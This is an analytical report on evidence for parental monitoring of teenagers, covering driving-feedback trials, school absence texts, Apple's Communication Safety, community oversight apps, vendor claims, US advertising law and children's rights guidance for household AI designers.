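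These results don't show that a report to parents works by itself. The parents in the successful group also had a 50-minute training session with a traffic-safety specialist, who taught them to ask open questions and listen to the answers. They later had a booster session and an online guide with 26 lessons. Yang and colleagues did not test the reports and the training separately, so either could account for most of the effect. Simons-Morton's trial is better evidence about the reports themselves.

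The families were also unusual. The teenagers had just been to court, which gave them a clear reason to drive carefully and their parents a clear reason to read the reports. Most of the families were well off, and nearly all the teenagers had their own car.

### Crashes and lasting effects

All three trials counted risky events instead of crashes, with some justification. Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* describes a study that followed 42 newly licensed drivers for 18 months and found that those who braked and turned sharply most often also had more crashes and near misses. But getting teenagers to brake and turn less sharply won't necessarily reduce crashes, because a boy might learn to brake gently while still looking at his phone.

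The trials probably did not count crashes because there would have been too few to show an effect reliably. In the same study, 42 drivers had 37 impacts in 18 months, including minor ones. At that rate, 80 drivers would have about 23 impacts in six months. If monitoring prevented a third of them, the total would fall to about 16, and a difference of seven could easily arise by chance.

The *Driver Coach Study* (2017), from Virginia Tech, used crashes and near-crashes as its outcome. A light and a tone alerted 92 newly licensed teenagers when they did something risky while driving, and their parents could log in to see feedback. The researchers concluded that six months of feedback was too short to instil safe habits, and that parents should stay involved for as long as possible. However, parents chose whether to log in, so a difference between the teenagers whose parents did and those whose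 parents didn't may reflect differences between the families as much as the effect of the feedback.

The other trials provide only limited evidence about how long the effects last. According to a press release about the insurance institute's trial, carried by Auto123, teenagers may become less cautious over time if they think their parents aren't paying attention. The Ohio trial had three months of active feedback and training, then three months of follow-up, but the published results combine all six months, so a large improvement could have faded without being visible in them.

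### AI dashcams for young drivers

An AI dashcam records what happens around a sharp stop, and its software also interprets the video, for example to detect that the driver is holding a phone. That could fill a gap, because Yang and colleagues had to rely on teenagers' own reports of using a phone while driving, and their device could detect an unfastened seat belt only in certain car models.

None of these trials tested such a camera, so they support it only by analogy. A sensor measures the force of braking directly, whereas an AI camera has to interpret images and might mistake a hairbrush for a phone. If it then alerts a parent, the driver has to defend herself against a false accusation. A camera pointed at the driver can also film her passengers, who have not agreed to be filmed.

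Many families may not want a dashcam. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes family recruitment and parent participation as disappointing, even though the device, DriveCam, reduced risky driving. People who join a dashcam trial may therefore be much keener on monitoring than those who find a camera already installed in a new car.

### Internet use in Chile

*Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use* (Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2018) compared two ways parents can respond to the time their children spend online. They can install software that limits it, or find out how much time their children spend and talk to them about it. The trial included 7,707 Chilean parents whose children were in seventh or eighth grade and had received a free computer and a year of free internet through a government programme. The children used the connection for about three hours a day.

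The researchers sent the parents weekly text messages for 14 weeks, randomly assigning each parent to one of four versions. Every message began with the hope that the child was making good use of the computer, and the control group received nothing more. A second group was also told how many megabytes their child had downloaded in a recent week, and whether this was more than, similar to or less than a typical child's total. A third group was instead offered help installing Microsoft's parental controls. The fourth group received both the figures and the offer.

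Families who got only the usage figures used 6% to 10% less internet than the control group, a reduction the researchers estimate at about eight minutes a day. That is a small change for most children, but the effect was concentrated among the heaviest users. It also depended on the content of the message, with use falling in the days after parents learned that their child had downloaded more than a typical child. This is good evidence that parents were responding to the figure and not just to a text about the computer.

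The offer of help with parental controls had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence about the software itself because only about 15% of parents accepted. If the software had cut internet use by a fifth in those homes, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 3%. However, the researchers also looked at the 564 families they had helped to install it and found no drop in internet use in the following days.

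The effect of the usage figures lasted at least the 12 weeks of data collected after the messages stopped. Gallego and colleagues think the messages may have changed how families handled the internet. In a follow-up survey, parents who had received the figures were slightly more likely to say they had punished their child over computer use (about 8.5%, compared with 7%). Some were also more likely to say they had discussed it calmly. The reductions were larger in single-parent homes, where it is presumably harder to see what a child is doing, and among parents who were already more involved in their child's schooling.

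Some parents got their text on the same day every week and others on a random day. Families on the random schedule used 10 to 15 fewer megabytes a day, a reduction about as large as the effect of including the figures in the texts. The timing of a text may therefore matter as much as the information in it, possibly because an unexpected message reminds parents to check what their child is doing.

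The researchers measured how much the children used the internet but could not see what they did online, so the eight-minute reduction might have come from time spent on homework, pornography or talking to a friend.

### Texts about missed classes and homework

Schools already have much of the information that parents would like to receive. *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology* (Bergman and Chan, 2021) reports that nearly half the parents surveyed heard from the school about their child's progress less than once every three months. More than half of the parents in the control group believed their child had missed no assignments in the past semester, but only about 20% of the children had missed none. Nearly half the parents also said their child did not tell them enough about school for them to be easily involved.

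Bergman and Chan wrote software that took data from teachers' electronic gradebooks and automatically texted parents. Monday texts listed any assignments the child had missed, and Wednesday texts listed any missed classes. A monthly text warned of any course average below 70%. The trial began in autumn 2015 and covered 1,137 students in 22 middle and high schools in West Virginia. The researchers randomly assigned whole grades within each school, so that students in the same grade would not affect each other's results.

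Students in the control group failed an average of 0.97 courses in the first year. The texts reduced this by 0.27, or about 28%. Students whose parents got texts also attended 34 more classes, an increase of 12%, although the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 2 to 66 classes. The second-year results were similar. Sending more than 32,000 texts cost about $63.

State test scores did not improve. Bergman and Chan point out that the tests had no consequences for students, who spent much less time on them than the test company expected. Marks on ordinary class tests rose by 0.10 of a standard deviation, which supports the explanation that students put little effort into the state tests. But the text messages may also have led students to attend class and hand in work without learning much more of what the state tested.

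The benefits were concentrated among high-school students and those with below-average grades. Middle-school students showed no clear gains, perhaps because they were doing better to begin with and their parents received fewer alerts. Parents who got the texts were more likely to contact the school, but the survey, which only 40% of parents answered, found no significant increase in daily conversations about schoolwork or in punishments.

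The volunteers may also have been unusually receptive, since only about a tenth of the households the researchers approached ended up in the trial. A later trial of about 7,000 parents in Washington, DC, addressed this by enrolling some parents automatically. More than 95% of the automatically enrolled parents stayed in, and Bergman and Chan report similar effects on students. Bergman had previously been paid to advise the company that supplied the gradebook system.

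Bergman had tested the idea earlier by typing the messages himself. In BOLD's *Engaging parents through technology improves academic outcomes*, he reports that texts to 242 parents reduced missed classes and assignments by 25%. One mother stopped getting the texts because her son had changed her phone number in the school's records.

### When the texts did not work

A similar trial in New York City found no clear effect on attendance. Balu, Porter and Gunton (2016), in *Can Informing Parents Help High School Students Show Up for School?*, randomly assigned 3,957 students in 11 high schools. The parents of half the students received a text on the evening of any day their child was absent, and a summary every Saturday. Over 71 school days, attendance was about 86% in both groups. The estimated difference was around half a day per student and could have been due to chance.

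Balu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The texts began in the second semester, when students had already settled into their habits, and went to every family, including many whose children rarely missed school. A parent who learns that a child is skipping school may also lack the time or help to do anything about it. And the schools already told parents about absences in other ways, such as automated phone calls.

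This last explanation seems most convincing. In New York, the texts mostly repeated information parents could already get, whereas in West Virginia many parents rarely heard from the school. The West Virginia texts also reported missed homework and missed classes, and students skipped individual classes much more often than whole days. But nobody directly tested whether these differences mattered, and the two school systems differ in many other ways.

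Other large studies of attendance have been more encouraging. The Hechinger Report describes a randomised experiment with 28,000 students at high risk of absence, in which giving parents personalised information reduced chronic absence by 10%. CSBA's *National study finds text messages to parents can reduce chronic absence* covers a study of 26,000 American elementary pupils. Younger children depend more on their parents to get to school, so that result is weaker evidence about teenagers.

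*Reducing Parent–School Information Gaps and Improving Education Outcomes* (Berlinski, Busso and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Chile with about 1,000 children in fourth to eighth grade. Some of their parents received texts about attendance, grades and behaviour for 18 months. Maths grades rose by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and attendance rose by 1.1 percentage points from 87%. The share of children who met the attendance requirement for moving up a grade rose by 4.7 points from 73%. The effects were larger for children at higher risk of repeating a year.

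Automated texts therefore help in some schools but not others. They cost so little that even a small benefit is worthwhile, but a company that cites only the West Virginia trial would be picking the best result.

### What the successful reports have in common

The reports that worked described specific behaviour. "Your son missed two chemistry classes last week" gives a parent something definite to discuss, and the son can fix it by attending. The same is true of a report that he drove at 80 miles per hour. The Chilean reports gave internet use in megabytes, but they included a comparison with a typical child so that parents could tell whether the number was high.

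The measurements were also fairly accurate, because they came from sensors, internet records or teachers' registers. One New York school left the trial because too many of its absence notices were wrong, but a parent can check a disputed absence with the teacher, and the answer does not depend on what the student was feeling.

Parents had some obvious ways to respond, such as phoning the school, asking about the missing essay or refusing to lend the car. Balu and colleagues suggested, however, that some parents in New York may have lacked the time or resources to deal with their child's absences.

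It probably also matters that teenagers know they are being monitored. The drivers could see the light or hear the alert, and in Ohio they had agreed to take part. The evidence from the text-message trials is less clear, because the researchers dealt mainly with parents. Some children must have found out, because in Chile over 40% of parents who received usage figures said they had discussed the messages with their child, about twice the share in the control group. None of the trials randomly assigned families to open or secret reports, so they cannot show how much the teenager's knowledge contributed.

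These shared features are a reasonable explanation of the results, but the trials did not test them separately, and the New York texts failed despite having most of them.

### From missed classes to private messages

Life360's speeding reports are similar to those tested in the driving trials, although they come with a map of everywhere the teenager goes. The weekly screen-time totals that some products report are similar to the information in the Chilean messages. These reports would probably have some effect, at least on teenagers who drive badly or spend far more time online than others.

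Messages about self-harm are much harder to measure than class attendance, because no record comparable to a school register can establish whether a girl who wrote that she wanted to die meant it or was joking. Mood is even harder to measure, because there is no agreed threshold for reporting "low mood this week" as there is for hard braking.

It is also less clear how a parent should respond. A missed essay usually just needs to be written, but a daughter who seems sad may need a doctor, a conversation or an evening alone, and the wrong response could make her feel worse. The Ohio parents had nearly an hour of training in how to talk about driving. Parents who receive an alert about suicide, a far more frightening subject, get a few lines of advice at most.

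Teenagers can also avoid message monitoring more easily than attendance reports. A boy who wants to pass chemistry has to attend the class where the teacher takes the register, but if his parents read his messages, he can move the conversation to another app in seconds. He also has more reason to try, because teenagers are least willing to let parents supervise their friendships and private feelings.

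The most important difference between these reports and self-harm alerts is what counts as success. A teenager who slows down or goes to class to avoid a report has done what her parents hoped, but one who stops writing about self-harm to avoid an alert may be in just as much danger. The number of alerts would fall, and a company could present this as an improvement even though it had only stopped detecting the problem. Researchers testing such alerts would have to ask teenagers how they were and whether they had found help.

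### Trust and autonomy

None of the results above includes a direct measure of whether teenagers' trust in their parents changed, or whether they felt that their choices were their own.

The nearest result comes from the Chilean school trial, where children whose parents got the texts reported significantly more family support and said that their parents were more involved in school matters. This is evidence that reports to parents don't have to damage the relationship. But support with schoolwork is not the same as trust, and many of the children were younger than 13. They might also have felt differently about a report on their friendships.

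The Chilean internet trial relied on parents' own reports of discussions, punishments and parenting style. Yang and colleagues asked both parents and teenagers how often and how well they talked about safe driving, but have not yet analysed the answers. Those data might show whether the training helped families talk without arguing.

Parents interviewed for *Leveraging traffic citations as teachable moments*, a study of a driving programme for teenagers with traffic tickets, mostly liked the fortnightly reports and said they led to conversations. One mother valued feedback from someone else because her daughter did not always want to hear it from a parent. An automated report could plausibly help in the same way, by sparing a mother from having to accuse her daughter herself. The daughter might agree, or she might feel that her mother had brought in a machine to back her up.

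## Tools that leave the teenager in control

Some phone software is designed to help teenagers directly and let them decide whether to involve an adult. It applies the same idea as a car alert that beeps when a teenager brakes too hard, which lets her correct herself whether or not her parents get a report. The best-known example is Apple's Communication Safety, which checks photos and videos on a child's device for nudity. Apple planned to combine it with alerts to parents of younger children, but dropped the alerts before releasing it.

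### The alerts Apple planned

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the original design, in which software on the child's phone would check images in the Messages app. If an image appeared sexually explicit, the phone would blur it and show the child a warning, sources of help and a reassurance that she didn't have to look. She would get a similar warning before sending such an image. Apple would not see any of the images.

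Parents could also choose to receive a message if a child aged 12 or under viewed the image despite the warning. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the child would first see a notice that her parents would be told, and she could prevent the message by leaving the image blurred. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 would get the warning about the image, but their parents would get no message.

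This plan was much more open than a hidden monitoring app, and the warning might have deterred some children from sending photos. But the message would have reached the parent only after the child had sent a photo, so it could have helped the parent stop a groomer from getting more photos, but not the first one.

### When the adult is the danger

Two weeks after the announcement, about 90 organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan in a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021). They pointed out that Apple assumed the "parent" account belonged to a parent who had a healthy relationship with the child. An abusive adult might control the account instead, and an alert could then endanger the child. The organisations thought LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were particularly at risk. They also warned that software of this kind often mistakes art or health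 information for sexual material, so a child might have to explain a picture that was not explicit.

In its published response to concerns about abusive homes, Apple said the feature affected only sexually explicit photos, so victims could still ask for help by text. This did not address the main objection, that the alert itself could provoke violence. A father who already hits his daughter might hit her again when he learns she has looked at a nude photo.

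The letter's argument was weaker for teenagers, because the alerts would have covered only children aged 12 and under. Most LGBTQ+ teenagers would not have been affected unless Apple later extended the alerts, which the organisations feared governments might force it to do. The letter also didn't mention that parents had to turn the alerts on.

Neither side estimated how many children alerts would endanger or how many they would rescue from groomers. Apple could not have estimated this from its own records, because an abusive parent's account looks like any other parent's. OpenAI has a similar problem with its alerts about ChatGPT conversations.

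Apple removed the alerts in November 2021, before the feature's public release. A news report quoted by Gruber (2021) said Apple did so because the alerts could endanger children who face violence or abuse from a parent. 9to5Mac likewise reported that Apple had acted on feedback that the alerts could put children at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had campaigned against the plan, welcomed the decision in *Victory*. It also noted that sample warnings now said "naked" instead of "sexually explicit", a phrase people often use as a pretext for blocking LGBTQ+ material.

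### How Communication Safety works now

Apple has since changed the rules for younger children and teenagers in different ways:

| Version | Under 13 | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of August 2021 | Warning, plus a message to parents who wanted one | Warning only |
| Release in late 2021 | Warning only | Warning only |
| From iOS 18 (2024) | Warning, plus a parent's passcode to see the image | Warning only |
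| From September 2025 | As before | Warning only, now on by default for every type of account |

Apple (2025) announced the new default for teenagers in June 2025 and says it took effect that September. Previously, the setting depended on how a family had set up the account. The software now also covers AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and some apps from other companies. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that the software would also detect gore and violence, starting with iOS 27.

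According to Apple, if someone sends a 14-year-old girl a nude photo, her phone blurs it and suggests that she message an adult she trusts, leave the conversation, block the sender or read advice online. She can also report the sender to Apple, which then receives the image and may pass it to the police. If she still wants to see the photo, the phone asks her to confirm and offers help again. Her parents are not told unless she tells them.

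A 12-year-old has less control, because if her parents have set a passcode for Screen Time, Apple's parental controls, one of them must enter it on her phone before she can see the blurred photo. Apple says that it will not notify the parent that she tried. A girl who is afraid of her father can leave the photo blurred without him finding out, which makes the passcode safer than the 2021 alerts. But the phone prompts children under 13 to talk to a parent or guardian, who may be the person they fear. TidBITS's *Communication safety requires a screen time password in latest systems* (2024) points out that the rule also creates a new kind of conversation between the child and her parents about what is appropriate to send and receive.

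False alarms do little harm to teenagers under this design. If the software mistakes a holiday photo for a nude, a teenager can tap through the warnings without anyone questioning her. Apple can therefore make its software more sensitive than monitoring apps, where a false alarm can start a family argument.

It is less clear how often the warnings change what children do. Families can choose to send Apple anonymous usage data. According to Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy*, the data include the proportion of images the software flags and the number of taps on "Ways to get help". These figures could show that children use the help menu, but not whether they escaped a blackmailer.

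### Letting parents and teenagers see each other's apps

With joint family oversight, parents and teenagers monitor each other. A mother and daughter, for example, can each see which apps are on the other's phone. They can also compare permissions, such as whether a game can use the microphone, and comment on what they find.

Mamtaj Akter, Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues built an Android app called CO-oPS to test a wider version of this idea, in which groups of relatives, friends or colleagues look after each other's phones. Every member has the same screens. Members can send each other advice, but they can't use the app to change each other's settings or see each other's messages or browsing. They can also hide any of their own apps from the group.

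The main field study is Akter, Alghamdi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security*. It followed 101 people in 22 groups for four weeks. Participants rated a series of statements from 1 to 5 at the start and at the end:

| What the statements measured | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to see the group's apps and permissions | 4.07 | 4.36 |
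| Awareness of the group's privacy and security habits | 3.95 | 4.37 |
| Trust in each other's privacy and security decisions | 3.61 | 4.28 |
| Trust in the group to care and keep information private | 4.03 | 4.22 |
| Feeling of belonging to the group | 4.09 | 4.20 (not significant) |
| Confidence in managing one's own privacy and security | 3.95 | 4.32 |

Of the 51 participants interviewed, 34 also said they had changed their own apps or permissions. In one exchange, a participant warned another that a Chinese video app had "a ton of permissions".

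These results provide little evidence about teenagers, because only six of the 101 participants were aged 13 to 17 and only two groups were all family. Trust rose the most, but the questions were about whether other people make sensible decisions about their phones. A girl could trust her father's judgement about microphone permissions and still expect him to be angry about her boyfriend.

The study also had no comparison group. The researchers gave participants weekly tasks, such as warning somebody about an unsafe app, which could have raised the scores for awareness and participation even if the app had little lasting effect. Another 29 people dropped out after the first week, and the researchers excluded everyone who did not finish. The people who remained may have liked the app more than those who left.

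### Equal screens, unequal power

About half of the participants whose use the researchers could track hid at least one app. They hid six on average, most often games, video streaming, banking and shopping apps. The researchers had suggested hiding apps as a task in the first week, so people might hide fewer without a prompt. Twenty of the 51 people interviewed felt that the study's app violated their privacy, while 13 thought that hiding apps defeated its purpose.

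A second analysis of the same study, *Examining Caregiving Roles to Differentiate the Effects of Using a Mobile App* (Akter, Kropczynski and colleagues, 2024), compared people whom others already asked for advice about phone privacy with the people who asked them. Those who received advice gained more confidence than the advisers, but they also hid significantly more apps, which the advisers saw as counterproductive. The roles depended on expertise, and a teenager may well be the family's expert, but the same disagreement seems likely between a worried parent and a child who wants privacy.

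The researchers had earlier tested CO-oPS with parents and teenagers in a laboratory study. According to *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025), both groups liked being able to review each other's apps and said it helped them start conversations about privacy. But parents were uncomfortable about giving up control, and teenagers felt it was not their place to supervise their parents. In related work, the researchers found that technically skilled teenagers worried more about the permissions on their parents' phones, while parents were more interested in which apps their teenagers used.

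The teenagers' reluctance is understandable, because a mother can confiscate her daughter's phone over an app she dislikes, while the daughter can only object to the apps on her mother's. Joint oversight may still be worth having, because a parent who has to show her own apps may think harder about what she asks to see. But a company could also market ordinary monitoring as "mutual".

Families could also bring in other relatives. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) reports that parents and teenagers in the same laboratory study both saw value in including grandparents, siblings or cousins they trusted. The parents worried that these relatives would blame them for what their teenagers did. If a girl's father is violent, an aunt who can see that something is wrong might help her more than any alert sent to her home.

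### Other designs, and how rarely companies sell them

Wisniewski's group had earlier divided teenagers' online self-protection into three skills. Self-monitoring means keeping track of their own behaviour, for example with a weekly total that only they see. Impulse control means stopping before they do something tempting that they may regret. A coaching message, like the one Apple shows before a teenager sends a photo, can help with this. Risk coping means dealing with trouble after it has begun, for instance by blocking a stranger or asking for advice.

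Designers can also let teenagers see information before their parents do. For example, an app could show a girl a weekly summary of her phone use on Friday and send it to her parents on Sunday. She could correct a mistake, or explain why she was online at 3 am before they asked. This would give her a chance to tell them herself, and older research links such disclosure to parents knowing more. The delay would be reasonable for screen time but not for a threat to her life.

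*Protection or Punishment?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) examined 58 popular Android parental control apps and 3,264 user reviews. Its main proposal is that controls should start stricter and loosen as children get older and learn to recognise and handle risks, with more reliance on spoken agreements. Apple's passcode rule is a crude version of this, because it lapses on a child's 13th birthday regardless of what the child has learned.

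Foos and Manning, in *The monitored generation*, suggest that permission to monitor should expire automatically after a fixed period, so that families have to discuss it again. A story in their essay shows why this might help. A student's parents had installed a tracking app while he was at school and insisted that he keep it at university. When he was 19, he spent a night at a friend's place and was not answering his phone at 8 am. His mother saw that he was not in his room and asked campus police to check on him. The essay collects young people's opinions and does not test the proposal.

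Few commercial products do any of this, as Wisniewski's group found in its review of Android safety apps. Academic designers have not done much better. *Designing Parental Monitoring and Control Technology*, by Iftikhar, ul Haq and colleagues, identified 15 papers from 2010 to mid-2020 that proposed tools for children's online safety. Eight included no study with users, and most of those relied on parental monitoring or automatic blocking. Some research prototypes were exceptions. FamiLync was built for parents and children to manage their phone use together, and Circle of Trust was designed to balance a teenager's privacy against her safety.

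The reviews are now several years old, and phone makers have added features since. But parents probably still choose and pay for most of these products, which is one reason for the shortage. Companies can more easily sell parents a product that promises to show them everything than one that promises to teach their teenager to manage without them.

### If she does not ask for help

The best argument against leaving teenagers in control is that those in most danger may be the least likely to ask for help. A girl who is being groomed may believe the man is her boyfriend, and he can tell her to ignore the warning. A boy whose blackmailer threatens to send his photos to his family has a strong reason to hide the blackmail from them. Communication Safety checks only images and video, so it would not react to a written threat or a message about suicide.

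The American campaign group NCOSE makes part of this argument in *VICTORY! Apple Extends Key Safety Features to 13 to 17-year-olds*. It says most victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) are aged 13 to 17. It welcomes the new default but objects that a teenager can still reveal an image after reading the warning.

The British government wants to remove that choice. In September 2026 it announced a law that would make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images on a phone, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Adults would have to prove their age to remove the block. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it was not "for a child to keep themselves out of harm's way". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child-safety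 groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning.

The government's evidence shows that the problem is serious, but not that warnings have failed. A British service for removing sexual images of children received 19 reports of sextortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Apple turned on its warnings for all teenagers only in September 2025, so most of that rise came earlier. Reports in six months of 2026 exceeded the 2025 total, but they come from users of every kind of phone, and some of the increase may be because more young people know about the service.

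None of the CO-oPS studies measured whether anyone came to less harm. The closest thing to a safety test of coaching is the Ohio driving trial. Warnings to the teenager alone reduced speeding, but hard braking and other risky events fell only when the researchers also involved the parents. But speeding is easy to recognise and correct, while a girl who trusts a groomer may not think she is doing anything dangerous.

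If a man asked a teenage girl for a nude photo, blocking the photo would protect her better than a warning, and unlike an alert to a parent, it would not expose her to that parent's anger. It would not stop him from persuading her to meet him.

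## How designers of household AI can weigh research against vendor claims

A company that builds an AI assistant for the home has to decide what to tell parents before there is good evidence about the effects. Vendors make confident claims, and the research is often too weak to confirm or refute them. Designers can still use both if they work out what each number measures.

### Four kinds of claim

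Designers need different evidence for each type of vendor claim: how many people use a product, how well it detects danger, how families feel about it, and whether teenagers are safer with it.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Many families use it | A count of active users, with a definition of "active" and the share who turned on the feature in question | Downloads, or every account ever opened |
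| It detects danger | An independent test on ordinary teenagers' activity, giving both false alarms and missed cases at the threshold the product uses | Messages scanned, alerts sent, or a single accuracy figure |
| Families feel better with it | Separate, confidential answers from parents and teenagers before and after, including those who stopped using it, and a comparison group | Favourable reviews, or a survey of parents who are current customers |
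| Teenagers are safer | A randomised trial, or a very good comparison of similar families, using outcomes recorded outside the product | Alert counts presented as lives saved, or stories about rescues |

Vendors often use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. Life360's chief executive cited the number of monthly users as proof of trust. GoGuardian presented the number of students its software had flagged as the number it had protected from physical harm. The counts of users and flagged students may both be correct.

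Tests of detection software have to use ordinary activity, because a company can easily design a test that makes its product look good. Suppose software catches 90% of suicidal messages and wrongly flags 2% of others. In a test with 500 messages of each kind, it would produce 450 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be correct. If only one in 1,000 messages in real homes is suicidal, about 4% of its alerts there would be correct.

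A vendor that can't meet the demanding standard for safety claims can make a narrower claim. To say "Our app tells you when your daughter's phone reaches school," for example, it only has to test the location feature.

### Holding research to the same standard

Designers who are sceptical of vendors may be too quick to accept studies that make monitoring look bad. Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* (2025) correctly reports that a number of studies found parental controls to have neutral or negative effects, but in the largest review of those studies, more found benefits than found harm. Most of the benefits were small or uncertain, which is a reason to doubt how much the controls help rather than evidence that they cause harm.

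The American Academy of Pediatrics describes a study of 945 young people aged 10 to 18. Those whose parents monitored them but left them some freedom were more open about what they did online, while those with more controlling parents hid more. The academy warns that much of this research was cross-sectional, meaning it measured people at only one point in time. The result therefore doesn't prove that control causes secrecy, but it does give designers a reason to test a less controlling design.

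Reports from parents alone cannot show that monitoring is harmless. Most parents in the MMGuardian survey thought a suicide alert had helped their relationship with their child, but nobody asked the children. Angry one-star reviews by children are equally poor evidence of how often monitoring does harm.

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. By that standard, the New York trial of absence texts is more informative than the Chilean study, which offered parents control software that few accepted, or the Dutch location survey, which included few parents who checked their child's location several times a day.

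Even pooled experiments need careful reading. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices*, by Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, reviews 11 studies of programmes that teach parents about online safety. In five randomised trials, the programmes reduced children's screen time by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.85. Results varied between the trials far more than chance would explain. The review also reports a "large" effect in three weaker studies, but the plausible range there is −4.36 to 8.16, which includes no effect and huge effects in either direction. Most of the studies measured screen time or bullying, so they offer designers little evidence about suicide alerts or cameras.

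### Deciding when both sides are weak

Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because an assistant that reports nothing will miss some emergencies. A simple calculation can at least make the designers' assumptions visible. Let *p* be the probability that the teenager is in danger, given what the software has detected. Let *B* be the harm that a report would prevent if she is, and *C* the harm it would do if she isn't. Reporting does more good than harm on average when

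*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that helping a teenager in real danger prevents 50 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. If every report of a real danger leads to useful help, the assistant should report when the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. If only one in ten does, the expected benefit falls to 5 times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. If telling a parent would prevent no harm, no probability is high enough to justify a report.

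These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Designers can still use the calculation to see what they disagree about. For example, one may think false alarms are harmless, while another may doubt that parents will know how to help. The designers also need a real probability to compare with the threshold. A classifier's score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of danger only if tests show that about 70% of messages with that score involved real danger.

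Severity raises *B*, which is why a possible suicide justifies a lower threshold than a missed curfew. Reversibility affects both quantities. A mother can apologise for asking an unnecessary question, but she cannot forget that her son is gay once software has told her. Age also matters, because a 16-year-old loses more privacy than a 10-year-old when a parent reads her messages and is better able to act on a direct warning from the assistant.

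Both kinds of error mostly harm the teenager. For the company, a missed suicide could bring a lawsuit and terrible publicity, while few people will hear about a false alert over a girl's joke. A company acting in its own interest would therefore probably send too many alerts, so someone who represents teenagers should have a say in the threshold.

Some testers already publish rules for weighing severe harms. In Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm makes a product at least "high" risk even if the harm is unlikely, and good results elsewhere cannot offset it. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle where to set an alert threshold, because missing a suicide threat and sending an alert that provokes a violent father are both severe harms.

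When the possible harm is modest and reversible, designers should start with the less intrusive version and add reports to parents if testing supports them. Adding reports later is easier than restoring a teenager's trust after they have found out about them. Designers have a better case for reporting first and studying the effects as they go when the danger is immediate and could kill the teenager.

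### What American advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it (FTC, 1984). A study commissioned afterwards does not excuse the company, although the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to act. The requirement also covers claims that an advertisement only implies, if the interpretation is reasonable. An advertisement that refers to "tests" or "studies" must have the level of support it mentions.

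How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts would expect. Safety claims face a stricter rule and, according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, need competent and reliable scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively. Misrepresenting how strong the evidence is also counts as deceptive. The FTC requires at least one randomised human trial for a claim to treat a serious disease, but a vendor's claim to detect suicidal messages is not obviously of that kind.

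A count of lives saved is an objective claim about safety, so a vendor should have scientific evidence for it before publishing it. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a parental-monitoring vendor over how well its product detects danger or protects children, but it has acted against such vendors over privacy. In 2010, EchoMetrix, which sold parents a program called Sentry that recorded children's chats and browsing, settled charges that it had not properly told parents it would share the information with marketers. The FTC said the only disclosure was a vague statement about 30 paragraphs into the licence agreement. In 2019, the agency acted against Retina-X, the maker of TeenShield and PhoneSheriff, after a hacker obtained text messages, locations and photos that the apps had collected. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to secure children's information and had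 told buyers how to hide the app's icon from the person they were monitoring.

The closest case on detection involves Evolv Technologies, whose AI security scanners were used by schools in 40 states. In November 2024, the FTC accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners found weapons. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student, and when school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The proposed settlement banned unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts. Software that scans messages also has to trade missed cases against false alarms, so a vendor that advertises few missed cases should also publish its false alarm rate at the same sensitivity.

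The FTC has continued to act against companies over claims about AI. In July 2024, the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which the FTC alleged, among other things, that they had falsely claimed their AI filtered out cyberbullying. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening", for a total of $930,000.

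American states are now testing similar arguments against chatbot companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to the company's page on parental controls. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites OpenAI advertisements assuring parents that ChatGPT had "always-on" protections for teenagers. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight more states filed coordinated lawsuits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing its products as safe while rushing safety tests. These are allegations, and they concern much more than parental alerts.

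### Children's rights and professional advice

Advertising law limits what a company can claim, but it doesn't cover how much a parent should see. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child addresses that question in General Comment No. 25, its guidance on applying the children's rights convention to digital technology. The committee says that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or done without the child's knowledge, and that anyone considering it should look for the least intrusive method that would work. It accepts that parents may monitor their children, but says the monitoring should be proportionate and change as the child's abilities develop.

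The committee also warns that careless monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or searching for sensitive information. It wants children to have confidential access to reliable health information, including about sexuality, and notes that privacy may be vital when a parent is the danger. It says children should be able to see and correct the data that companies and other people store about them. A 15-year-old should therefore be able to read whatever a household assistant has written about her. Google's camera summaries do not currently allow this.

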